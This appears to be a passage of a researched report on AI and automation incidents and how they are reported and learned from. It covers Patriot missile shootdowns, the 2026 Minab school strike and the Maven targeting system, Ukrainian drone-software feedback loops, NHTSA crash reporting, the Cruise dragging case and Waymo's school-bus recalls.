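On 2 April the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the computer was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired by itself once it was ready. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A hasty remedy for the first accident had helped cause the second by changing the effect of a routine order, which the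 officer either did not know or forgot under pressure.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a US Central Command summary that differs significantly from this account. In the summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. Hawley, by contrast, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. Other analysts think Patriot radars could produce such tracks when they operate close together and follow the same aircraft. If so, the second battery's report came from the same fault and did not confirm that the jet was a missile.

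Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary, which did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* has a smaller defect. It lists the US Navy, rather than the Army, as the organisation that deployed the Patriot, so a search for failures of Army systems could miss it.

### Known problems without a fix

The Defense Science Board reviewed these two shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified. The public summary identifies three general weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, air-defence systems did not share enough information, and the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

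The Patriot's failure rate depends on what the failures are counted against. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a figure that matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a Patriot that is about to fire. The Board points to 41,000 coalition flights and perhaps millions of occasions on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. By that measure the failures were extremely rare, although even a tiny error rate can cause deaths when there are so many occasions for error.

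All three weaknesses were known before the shootdowns. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had won support for a proper fix. Testers had also found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not correct the problem or cover it in operators' training. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He writes that, after the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's account of his own paper, but the exercises and tests support it.

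At Dhahran, the programme office made a fix quickly but misjudged how urgently users needed it. Before 2003, people had reported the main problems and partly analysed them, but nobody with the authority to order a remedy made sure it was carried out. A better reporting form would have helped little in either case.

Hawley credits the Army with real changes afterwards. It added oversight of decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests of upgraded software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, a restriction still in force when Hawley wrote. This protects aircraft, but there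 is often too little time to request permission before a ballistic missile arrives.

The Board's main remedy was to give operators more control. Hawley doubts that this will work unless operators are much better prepared, because people are bad at watching a machine through hours of boredom and then taking over within a minute. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

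### Where such accidents begin

Political scientists have usually explained military accidents with one of two theories. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents" theory, some systems inevitably fail because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee (complexity) and trouble spreads before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). The more hopeful theory of "high-reliability organisations" draws on groups such as aircraft-carrier crews, which run dangerous technology safely by deferring to experienced people and studying their failures.

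Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both start too late, once the system is in use. His own account starts with how the military buys software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, and contractors then design, build and test the system. Operators have little say until the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding thinks this leads to accidents in three ways: the controls are confusing, developers miss hazards that users could have pointed out, and known hazards stay because it is too late to remove them. Hawley told him that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already paid for it.

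Ding reads Dhahran as evidence for his theory. He argues that the accident was not "normal", because engineers understood the cause and had a fix, and that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. The second claim is hard to accept, because the people who misjudged how long crews ran the system worked in an Army office and had the Israeli data. A high-reliability organisation is supposed to ask users how they operate a machine and to take odd reports seriously. There was also still time to change the code, which took five days. Earlier feedback from operators might not have helped much, since the original designers were preparing for a different kind of war.

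Ding has a stronger case with the Tornado, because testing had exposed the classification problem and the system was still used in the war without a fix. More experienced operators might not have saved the aircraft, as they would also have had only a minute to decide and would have lacked the same information. Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, and Ding accepts that the false tracks would have been difficult to discover during development. Hawley draws on all three explanations. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents, says Patriot units fell short of high reliability, and criticises what he calls the "irreversible waterfall" of military purchasing. The theories are partly compatible, and Ding allows that poor purchasing can produce the complex systems and unprepared crews that the other two describe.

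For contrast, Ding looks at Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops its tools in short cycles with constant feedback from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, its flight-planning software struggled with the number of flights, and the team made several fixes within 12 hours with users' help. This is encouraging, but it is one success in a 17-day operation, and Ding compares it with three sets of accidents that he chose because they were accidents. To show that the waterfall method makes accidents more likely, he would also need to know how many systems built that way have run for years without an accident.

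Official investigations make his theory harder to test because they tend not to look beyond the people who used the system. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the ship's display did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An engineer at RCA, the contractor, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s but lost the argument. The Defense Department's 153-page investigation report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

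## AI in combat: Ukraine's drone units and the US campaign against Iran

In 1991, programmers took five days to correct the Patriot's clock error, and the new software took another ten to reach Dhahran. Ukraine's drone units have shortened both steps, largely by dealing directly with manufacturers. In the 2026 US air campaign against Iran, by contrast, an analyst's note about a site in Minab never reached the database that target planners used, and American missiles hit the primary school there about seven years after the analyst wrote it.

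### From a missed truck to a software update

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are small, cheap and disposable. A pilot steers each one by live video, and Russian jamming often cuts the link just before the drone arrives. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of these drones failed to reach their targets.

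Manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the pilot fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is an estimate rather than the result of a trial in which the same crews flew with and without the software, and the gain probably varies a lot with weather, jamming and the pilot's skill.

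A hypothetical fault shows how the repair works. On a bright day with snow on the ground, the software stops tracking a truck and follows its shadow instead, and the drone explodes in a field. The explosion destroys any flight log on board. The crew still has the video it recorded and any flight data the drone sent back (height, speed, signal strength), but both end when the link is lost. If a reconnaissance drone was filming from above, its footage may show where the attack drone went afterwards.

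The crew sends the clips to the manufacturer's engineers, often through an ordinary messaging app. An engineer asks which camera and software version the drone carried, then runs the video through the tracking program until the lock jumps to the shadow again. She changes the program, tests it on a range and sends the new version back to the unit, whose workshop loads it onto the drones the unit has not yet flown.

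This loop works well partly because the person who saw the failure wants the next drone to hit its target and can contact someone able to change the code, without waiting for a headquarters to validate the observation. But because the chat is private, a second unit with drones from the same batch may lose several to the same problem with shadows before it hears of the update, and a rival manufacturer whose software has the same weakness may never hear of it.

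Manufacturers, officials and soldiers have described fixes taking anywhere from days for a changed setting to weeks for new software. These times are hard to compare because people measure from different starting points. A manufacturer may count from the day its engineers understood the fault, while the crew would count from the first drone it lost. The reported times also tend to leave out faults that nobody fixed. Rushing a fix can let new faults through, because an engineer who tests it for one afternoon may not notice that the new version loses track of trucks in fog.

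Some faults are outside the control of both the unit and the drone's manufacturer. LondonLovesBusiness' *‘Shield Trump, abandon Ukraine’* (2026) reports that on the night of 13–14 October 2026, the satellite internet service Starlink changed its operating settings without warning and slowed terminals that Ukrainian forces used for drone operations, including systems for interceptor drones. An engineer who received complaints the next morning could have spent hours looking for a fault in her own code.

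### Ukraine's pools of battlefield data

The engineer can correct the shadow fault with a few clips, but she needs thousands to train software that recognises vehicles in snow, fog and darkness. Several Ukrainian organisations collect such clips. One is OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored 2 million hours of footage from more than 15,000 crews since 2022. The count is his own, and it doesn't show how much of the footage is useful for training, because somebody has to label what each clip contains.

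The Ukrainian government set up Brave1 in 2023 to connect soldiers, developers and investors. In January 2026 Brave1 launched the Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, where approved developers can train and test models on combat data, initially for detecting and intercepting attack drones. That month the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine would let allies train their models on its data.

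Brave1 also runs Test in Ukraine, a programme for foreign manufacturers that it announced in 2025. The manufacturer sends its product and trains Ukrainian forces online to use it, and they try it and send back a report. The manufacturer gets feedback from people who have no stake in selling the product, but it has to trust their account of conditions it did not see.

The government also gives units points for strikes that they can prove on video, and units spend the points on equipment in Brave1's online shop. This is a clever way to get busy people to file records, but it favours hits. A clip of a drone chasing a shadow earns nothing, so the crew has less reason to upload it. A developer who studied only the rewarded clips would overestimate how well the guidance works.

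Strikes on the wrong target are harder to learn from than misses, which a crew notices at once. If the software labels a civilian van as military and the drone hits it, the video may look like a success. Nobody will then report the error to an engineer, and faster updates won't fix it.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software for planning and running military operations. It combines more than 150 data inputs so that staff can see them together, choose targets and coordinate forces, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, as quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

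The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

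Broadly, intelligence about possible targets goes into Maven, software that helps staff turn it into a list that fits the operation's aims. People, traditionally including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, review the list before anyone fires. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing such a list used to take hours and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

### The school in Minab

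The sites in Maven included a compound in Minab, in southern Iran, which US databases listed as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was one of the recommended targets for the first day. The building had become the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school by the time two Tomahawk missiles hit it and its grounds on 28 February.

No authority has published a final death toll. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In late November, ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) listed 156 dead: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media have reported 168 dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Early accounts that described most of the victims as girls appear to be wrong.

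The Guard Corps had once used the land, but by about 2017 walls divided the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, so the school kept its military label.

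The planners also relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times finding cited in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is odd, because an image from early 2019 should have shown the pitch and the painted walls. The imagery may have been somewhat older than reported or too coarse, or someone may have looked at it without recognising the school.

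### Nine months of investigation

By early March an initial internal review had found that US forces were probably responsible for the school strike, and a preliminary finding attributed it to outdated targeting data. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered a fuller investigation that month, and in May he told Congress that he was committed to transparency. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

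The fullest account so far comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously in September. They described smaller failures that added up: old intelligence, a rushed plan, too much reliance on AI, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Readers cannot check this account against the report, and the officials said they were limited in what they could share.

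The Pentagon's report on the school strike in Iran had reportedly been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, Pentagon officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said at the time that the investigation was still under way. On 27 November, more than three weeks after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions and that Washington had not accepted responsibility.

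Congress has tried to force disclosure. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would oblige the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline is weak because the 30 days do not start while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) describes a Senate provision restricting Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel expenses until the department releases certain information about its operations. In November Republicans were seeking to remove the restriction, according to LondonLovesBusiness, which cited NBC News. Negotiators expected a final text in early December.

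The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a UN fact-finding mission, which did not wait for the Pentagon's conclusions, found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. The mission also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at and were not stray shots meant for the base next door. The US State Department rejected the report and said it gave the findings no credibility.

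### A data failure, an AI failure or a verification failure

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, treats Minab as a failure of data. A label in the database had been wrong for about a decade, and the software processed it without error. He argues that a person who consulted the same database would have made the same mistake, so the analysts and database managers who left the label uncorrected should check old entries and update them more often.

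Santoro is right that a more accurate model would not have helped if it treated the label as fact. His claim about the human reader is less certain. A person who only looked up the entry would have been misled, but the older review process also involved imagery specialists, and a recent picture would have shown a school. Nobody can tell whether a slower review would have obtained such a picture. He also wrote in June, three months before the officials described how staff had relied on Maven.

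According to those accounts, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users' ideas of what such tools do often differ from the contract.

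If this is accurate, some of the staff relied on the software for a check that the vendor had left to the staff. The software could then have worked as designed and still made the error more likely. It is reasonable to call this an "AI failure" if the phrase covers how people used the system as well as what the code did. The OECD's definition of an incident covers both, since it includes harm that follows indirectly from an AI system's use. On that reading, responsibility for fixing the problem falls to Palantir and to the Pentagon offices that buy the software, test it and train its users.

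Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon has the capacity for this work. In January it told its offices to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and it gave a special board the power to waive testing requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI but named no office to ensure this. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that people are more likely to defer to recommendations that are fluent and give precise coordinates. None of this shows that a language model had any part in choosing the school.

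The UN mission instead examined commanders' duties, which apply whatever their software or database shows. It concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target, and that this went beyond negligence because the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. On this view, Central Command and the defence secretary have to act, since they decide how much each target is checked and by how many people.

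Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. These reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years. Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

| If people call it | Who has to act | Likely remedy | What could still go wrong |
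|---|---|---|---|
| A data failure | The intelligence agencies that maintain the target database | Recheck old entries and connect analysts' notes to the database | Staff still assume that the software checks each entry |
| An AI failure | Palantir and the Pentagon offices that buy and test Maven | Add warnings about old or conflicting intelligence, and teach users what the software does not check | The warnings miss some errors, and staff trust the list more because the warnings exist |
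| A verification failure | Central Command and the defence secretary | Require a recent image and a civilian-harm review, and hire people to do both | Wrong entries keep arriving, and tired reviewers let some through |

The evidence supports parts of all three descriptions, and of the three remedies, verification covers the most cases. A fresh look at the site could have caught the error whether it came from a database, a model or a tired analyst. But an order to verify more carefully achieves little if the plan leaves no time for it. Santoro recommends that no investigation end with a finding about only the data or only the system without evaluating the other. The preliminary finding named only the data, so it would fail that test, and almost no one except the database's managers would have to change how they work.

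The UN mission reported that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead described an old label on a fixed facility. Both could be true, but if the commander was the main reason for the strike, correcting the label might not have taken the school off the target list.

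### Speed, secrecy and who may read the findings

In Ukraine, someone who sees a drone miss can report it the same day and may have new software within weeks. At Minab, the warning existed for about seven years before the strike, and the official findings were still secret nine months after it. The Minab investigators have a harder task than someone reporting that a drone hit a snowfield, for which nobody faces prosecution. They have to establish who knew what in an inquiry into the deaths of 120 children, and they know that a court may read their report. That can justify spending months on the report, but it doesn't justify leaving other users without a warning in the meantime.

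After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Some staff thought they already had a very similar check. The person said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Users got this fix before the public, or apparently Congress, had seen the Pentagon's report or any other official analysis of the cause, and outsiders cannot judge whether it addresses the right cause.

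Ukraine also keeps its combat data from the public, since a list of conditions in which a guidance system fails would help Russia. But it shows the data to people who can improve the software, including approved companies and, under Fedorov's plan, allies. In the Minab case, by contrast, the people known to have seen the findings are mostly investigators and officials. Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, with technical experts and some foreign allies, but there was no published report for them to work from. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has entered the case in the military's joint lessons archive.

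Several facts that would help settle the dispute remain classified or unknown:

- what Maven displayed about the site, including whether staff could see the age of the imagery;
- whether Claude or any other language model handled the entry;
- who approved the target, and what they checked;
- why the 2019 note never reached the main database;
- how many other entries in the database were wrong.

The last of these matters most for anyone still using the system. If Maven's new checks have found anomalies, other entries probably had problems too, but "some" could mean a few or hundreds. Ukraine's public figures have a similar gap. They cover hours of video and successful strikes, but not how often guidance software locked onto the wrong target and hit it.

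## Crash reports for automated cars

Companies that run automated cars on American roads can keep much less secret than the Pentagon could after Minab. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required them to report crashes under its Standing General Order. They have five days to report a crash that sends someone to hospital, and the government publishes most of what they write.

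### What companies must report

According to Inside Global Tech (2021), NHTSA served the first order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers. The order covers "automated driving systems", which do all the driving in at least some conditions and are used in robotaxis. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a person keeps paying attention.

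The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Under it, a company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Without those 30 seconds, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The deadline depends on the result of the crash:

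| Result | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| None of the above, but a vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Only damage, probably above $1,000 (or less, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle) | 15th of the next month | No report |

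The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the information is unverified. A robotaxi that touches nothing can still count as "involved" in a crash if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed. If several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

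The form has fields for the worst injury, the damage, the airbags, the car's movement before the crash and what data exist, followed by a narrative in the company's own words. If a company learns something materially new about a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month.

Companies can request confidentiality from NHTSA for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. In the narrative, they must bracket the specific words they want withheld. These three fields are the ones an outside engineer would most want to read. Without the version, for example, she can't tell whether five similar crashes happened before or after an update.

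The penalty for a late, incomplete or false report is up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order covers only crashes, so nobody has to file a report if a robotaxi misses a child by a foot, although NHTSA can still investigate.

### How the order has changed

In 2021 companies had to report a serious crash within one day and send an update on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). An amendment in 2023 added a report, due within five days, for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The April 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, gave companies five days to report any serious crash. It also removed the requirement to report Level 2 crashes when the only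 trigger was a tow, and introduced a $1,000 threshold for minor damage.

NHTSA said the 2025 changes removed unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, objected that the changes cut some useful reporting and did little about companies that under-report. Extending the deadline is easier to defend than dropping tow-away crashes from the reporting requirement, because a company with five days to review its video has less excuse for an incomplete first report.

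In 2026 NHTSA asked to extend the data collection and modify it again. Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, both commented on 4 May. The Department of Transportation's supporting statement for the request still lists the April 2025 order as the latest version. That order runs for three years, so the duty to report will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

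### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. It braked, hit her and stopped, then drove towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, used the car's logs to work out why it had moved again. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact instead of staying put. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person.

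Cruise had the video by the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. Staff planned to play the full video without commentary. In some meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

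Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order and out of its ten-day update. The form's fixed fields mostly cover what a car did before and during a crash, so the natural place to describe the dragging was the narrative section, which Cruise wrote itself.

Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise was paying, judged the company fairly leniently. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

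The fines came to about $2.1 million: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. California also suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, which hurt the company far more than the fines. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition.

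### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to wait while a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 a news story described a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, going around a stopped bus while children were getting off. There was no collision, so the Standing General Order did not apply. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) confirms that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of the story. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it likely that they had done this before.

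They had. Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files when it recalls a product:

- **20 August 2025:** A software release changes how the car predicts what other road users will do. It reaches most of the fleet in mid-September.
- **22 September:** Waymo's monitoring picks up a car that slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on too early. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case.
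- **October:** Engineers look into a rising rate of such events and find the cause.
- **5–17 November:** Waymo installs a fix in every affected car.
- **2 December:** Its safety board decides on a recall, which it files on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems.

The cause was an interaction between two features. Waymo had designed the car to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the August release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the car moved off. Waymo had finished the repair more than two weeks before deciding on the recall, so no cars had to go to a garage, but the recall put the cause and the dates on public record.

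The recall report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had more evidence because its buses carry cameras. By late November it had documented 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road, according to a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off, and NHTSA asked the company in an email whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

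School Bus Fleet reported that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, but that could no longer explain new violations by January, when the count reached 23. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a district spokesperson saying that the violations continued after the recall. It also reports nine in Atlanta "since May 2025". If any of those happened before the August release, the fault described in the recall report cannot explain them.

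At least one later case of a car passing a school bus had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A software fix for the August fault would not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

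In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The fix may well have cured the fault it was written for, but it clearly did not stop the cars from passing buses. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although a citation requires somebody to see the pass and write it up, and schools close for the summer.

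Another problem seems to have returned. Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, and it limited freeway driving while engineers worked on a remedy. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes, and again because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

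### From crashes to a rate

Waymo publishes its mileage, so anyone can turn its crash reports into a rate. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's figures by crash type add up to 79 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle:

79 crashes / 271.3 million miles = 0.29 crashes per million miles

Waymo puts the human rate on comparable streets at 1.61, so its own rate is about 82 per cent lower. Average local drivers would have had roughly 437 such crashes over the same distance.

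Airbag deployments are a good measure because nobody has to judge whether one happened. Injuries are harder to count, since people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles to allow for this. Its own rate is 0.67, again 82 per cent lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 per cent. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data and could be wrong for Phoenix or San Francisco.

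Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Robotaxi rates count crashed vehicles, so the human rates compared with them must do the same. The national figures are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers first had to decide which reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have called the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met this threshold.

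That left Waymo with 64 driverless crashes in almost 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, according to the counts in Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower overall, 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance at their average rate.

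The reports behind these rates also have faults. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code the crash narratives and compared the results with the form's fixed fields. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searches for "None" finds almost only Waymo reports. Towing is a poor sign of crash severity because companies also tow undamaged cars that cannot resume driving by themselves.

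The narratives also omit a good deal. In at least 20 of the 112 crashes in which the form recorded an airbag, the narrative did not mention it. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model identified this from the company's narrative in only seven.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how replacing average drivers with robotaxis would affect its streets. Critics want a higher standard. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful, sober taxi driver would need a comparison with similar drivers.

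Nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober drivers well, because police record how many drunk drivers crash but not how many miles sober people drive. Insurance data can help test a narrower question, whether Waymo's cars do better because they are newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety aids, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

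Driverless crashes may appear less severe than human crashes partly because many robotaxis are empty. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a robotaxi with no passenger, so there was nobody inside to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity. Empty cars do mean fewer injuries, but this part of the gap is not evidence of better driving.

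The published comparisons also leave out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city roads mapped in advance. Within those limits, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver is strong and comes from both inside and outside the company. It does not apply to other companies' cars or to snowy roads.

### Logs, miles and recalls

Waymo builds the driving system, owns the cars and operates them, so it holds nearly all the evidence, whereas the hospital depends on the vendor of its transcription tool. Waymo's monitoring caught the first school-bus failure without anyone complaining, and once the company had a fix, it installed it across the fleet in only 12 days. NHTSA can demand records, set deadlines and order a recall if a company refuses to make one, and few other regulators of AI have comparable powers.

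Known mileage is the most unusual advantage, but also the least secure, because the order requires companies to report crashes but not to publish how far their fleets drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a makeshift rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles by dividing incidents from a public archive by the autonomous miles driven in California, but it cautions that the archive includes near misses and incidents from other places.

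Even good mileage data would not show how reliably Waymo's cars stop for school buses, because a car can only fail to stop for a bus when it meets one. Waymo says its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". An exact count of encounters, together with the number of times the cars drove past, would give a failure rate per encounter. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's.

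## Adverse-event reports for medical AI

Reporting under NHTSA's order starts with a crash, which is hard to miss. A medical AI error can be much less visible, because a scan that software wrongly passes as normal looks like any other normal scan. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also depends largely on somebody noticing a failure and reporting it. Of the 1,357 AI medical devices on the US market, 78 per cent are for radiology (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

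### Who has to report

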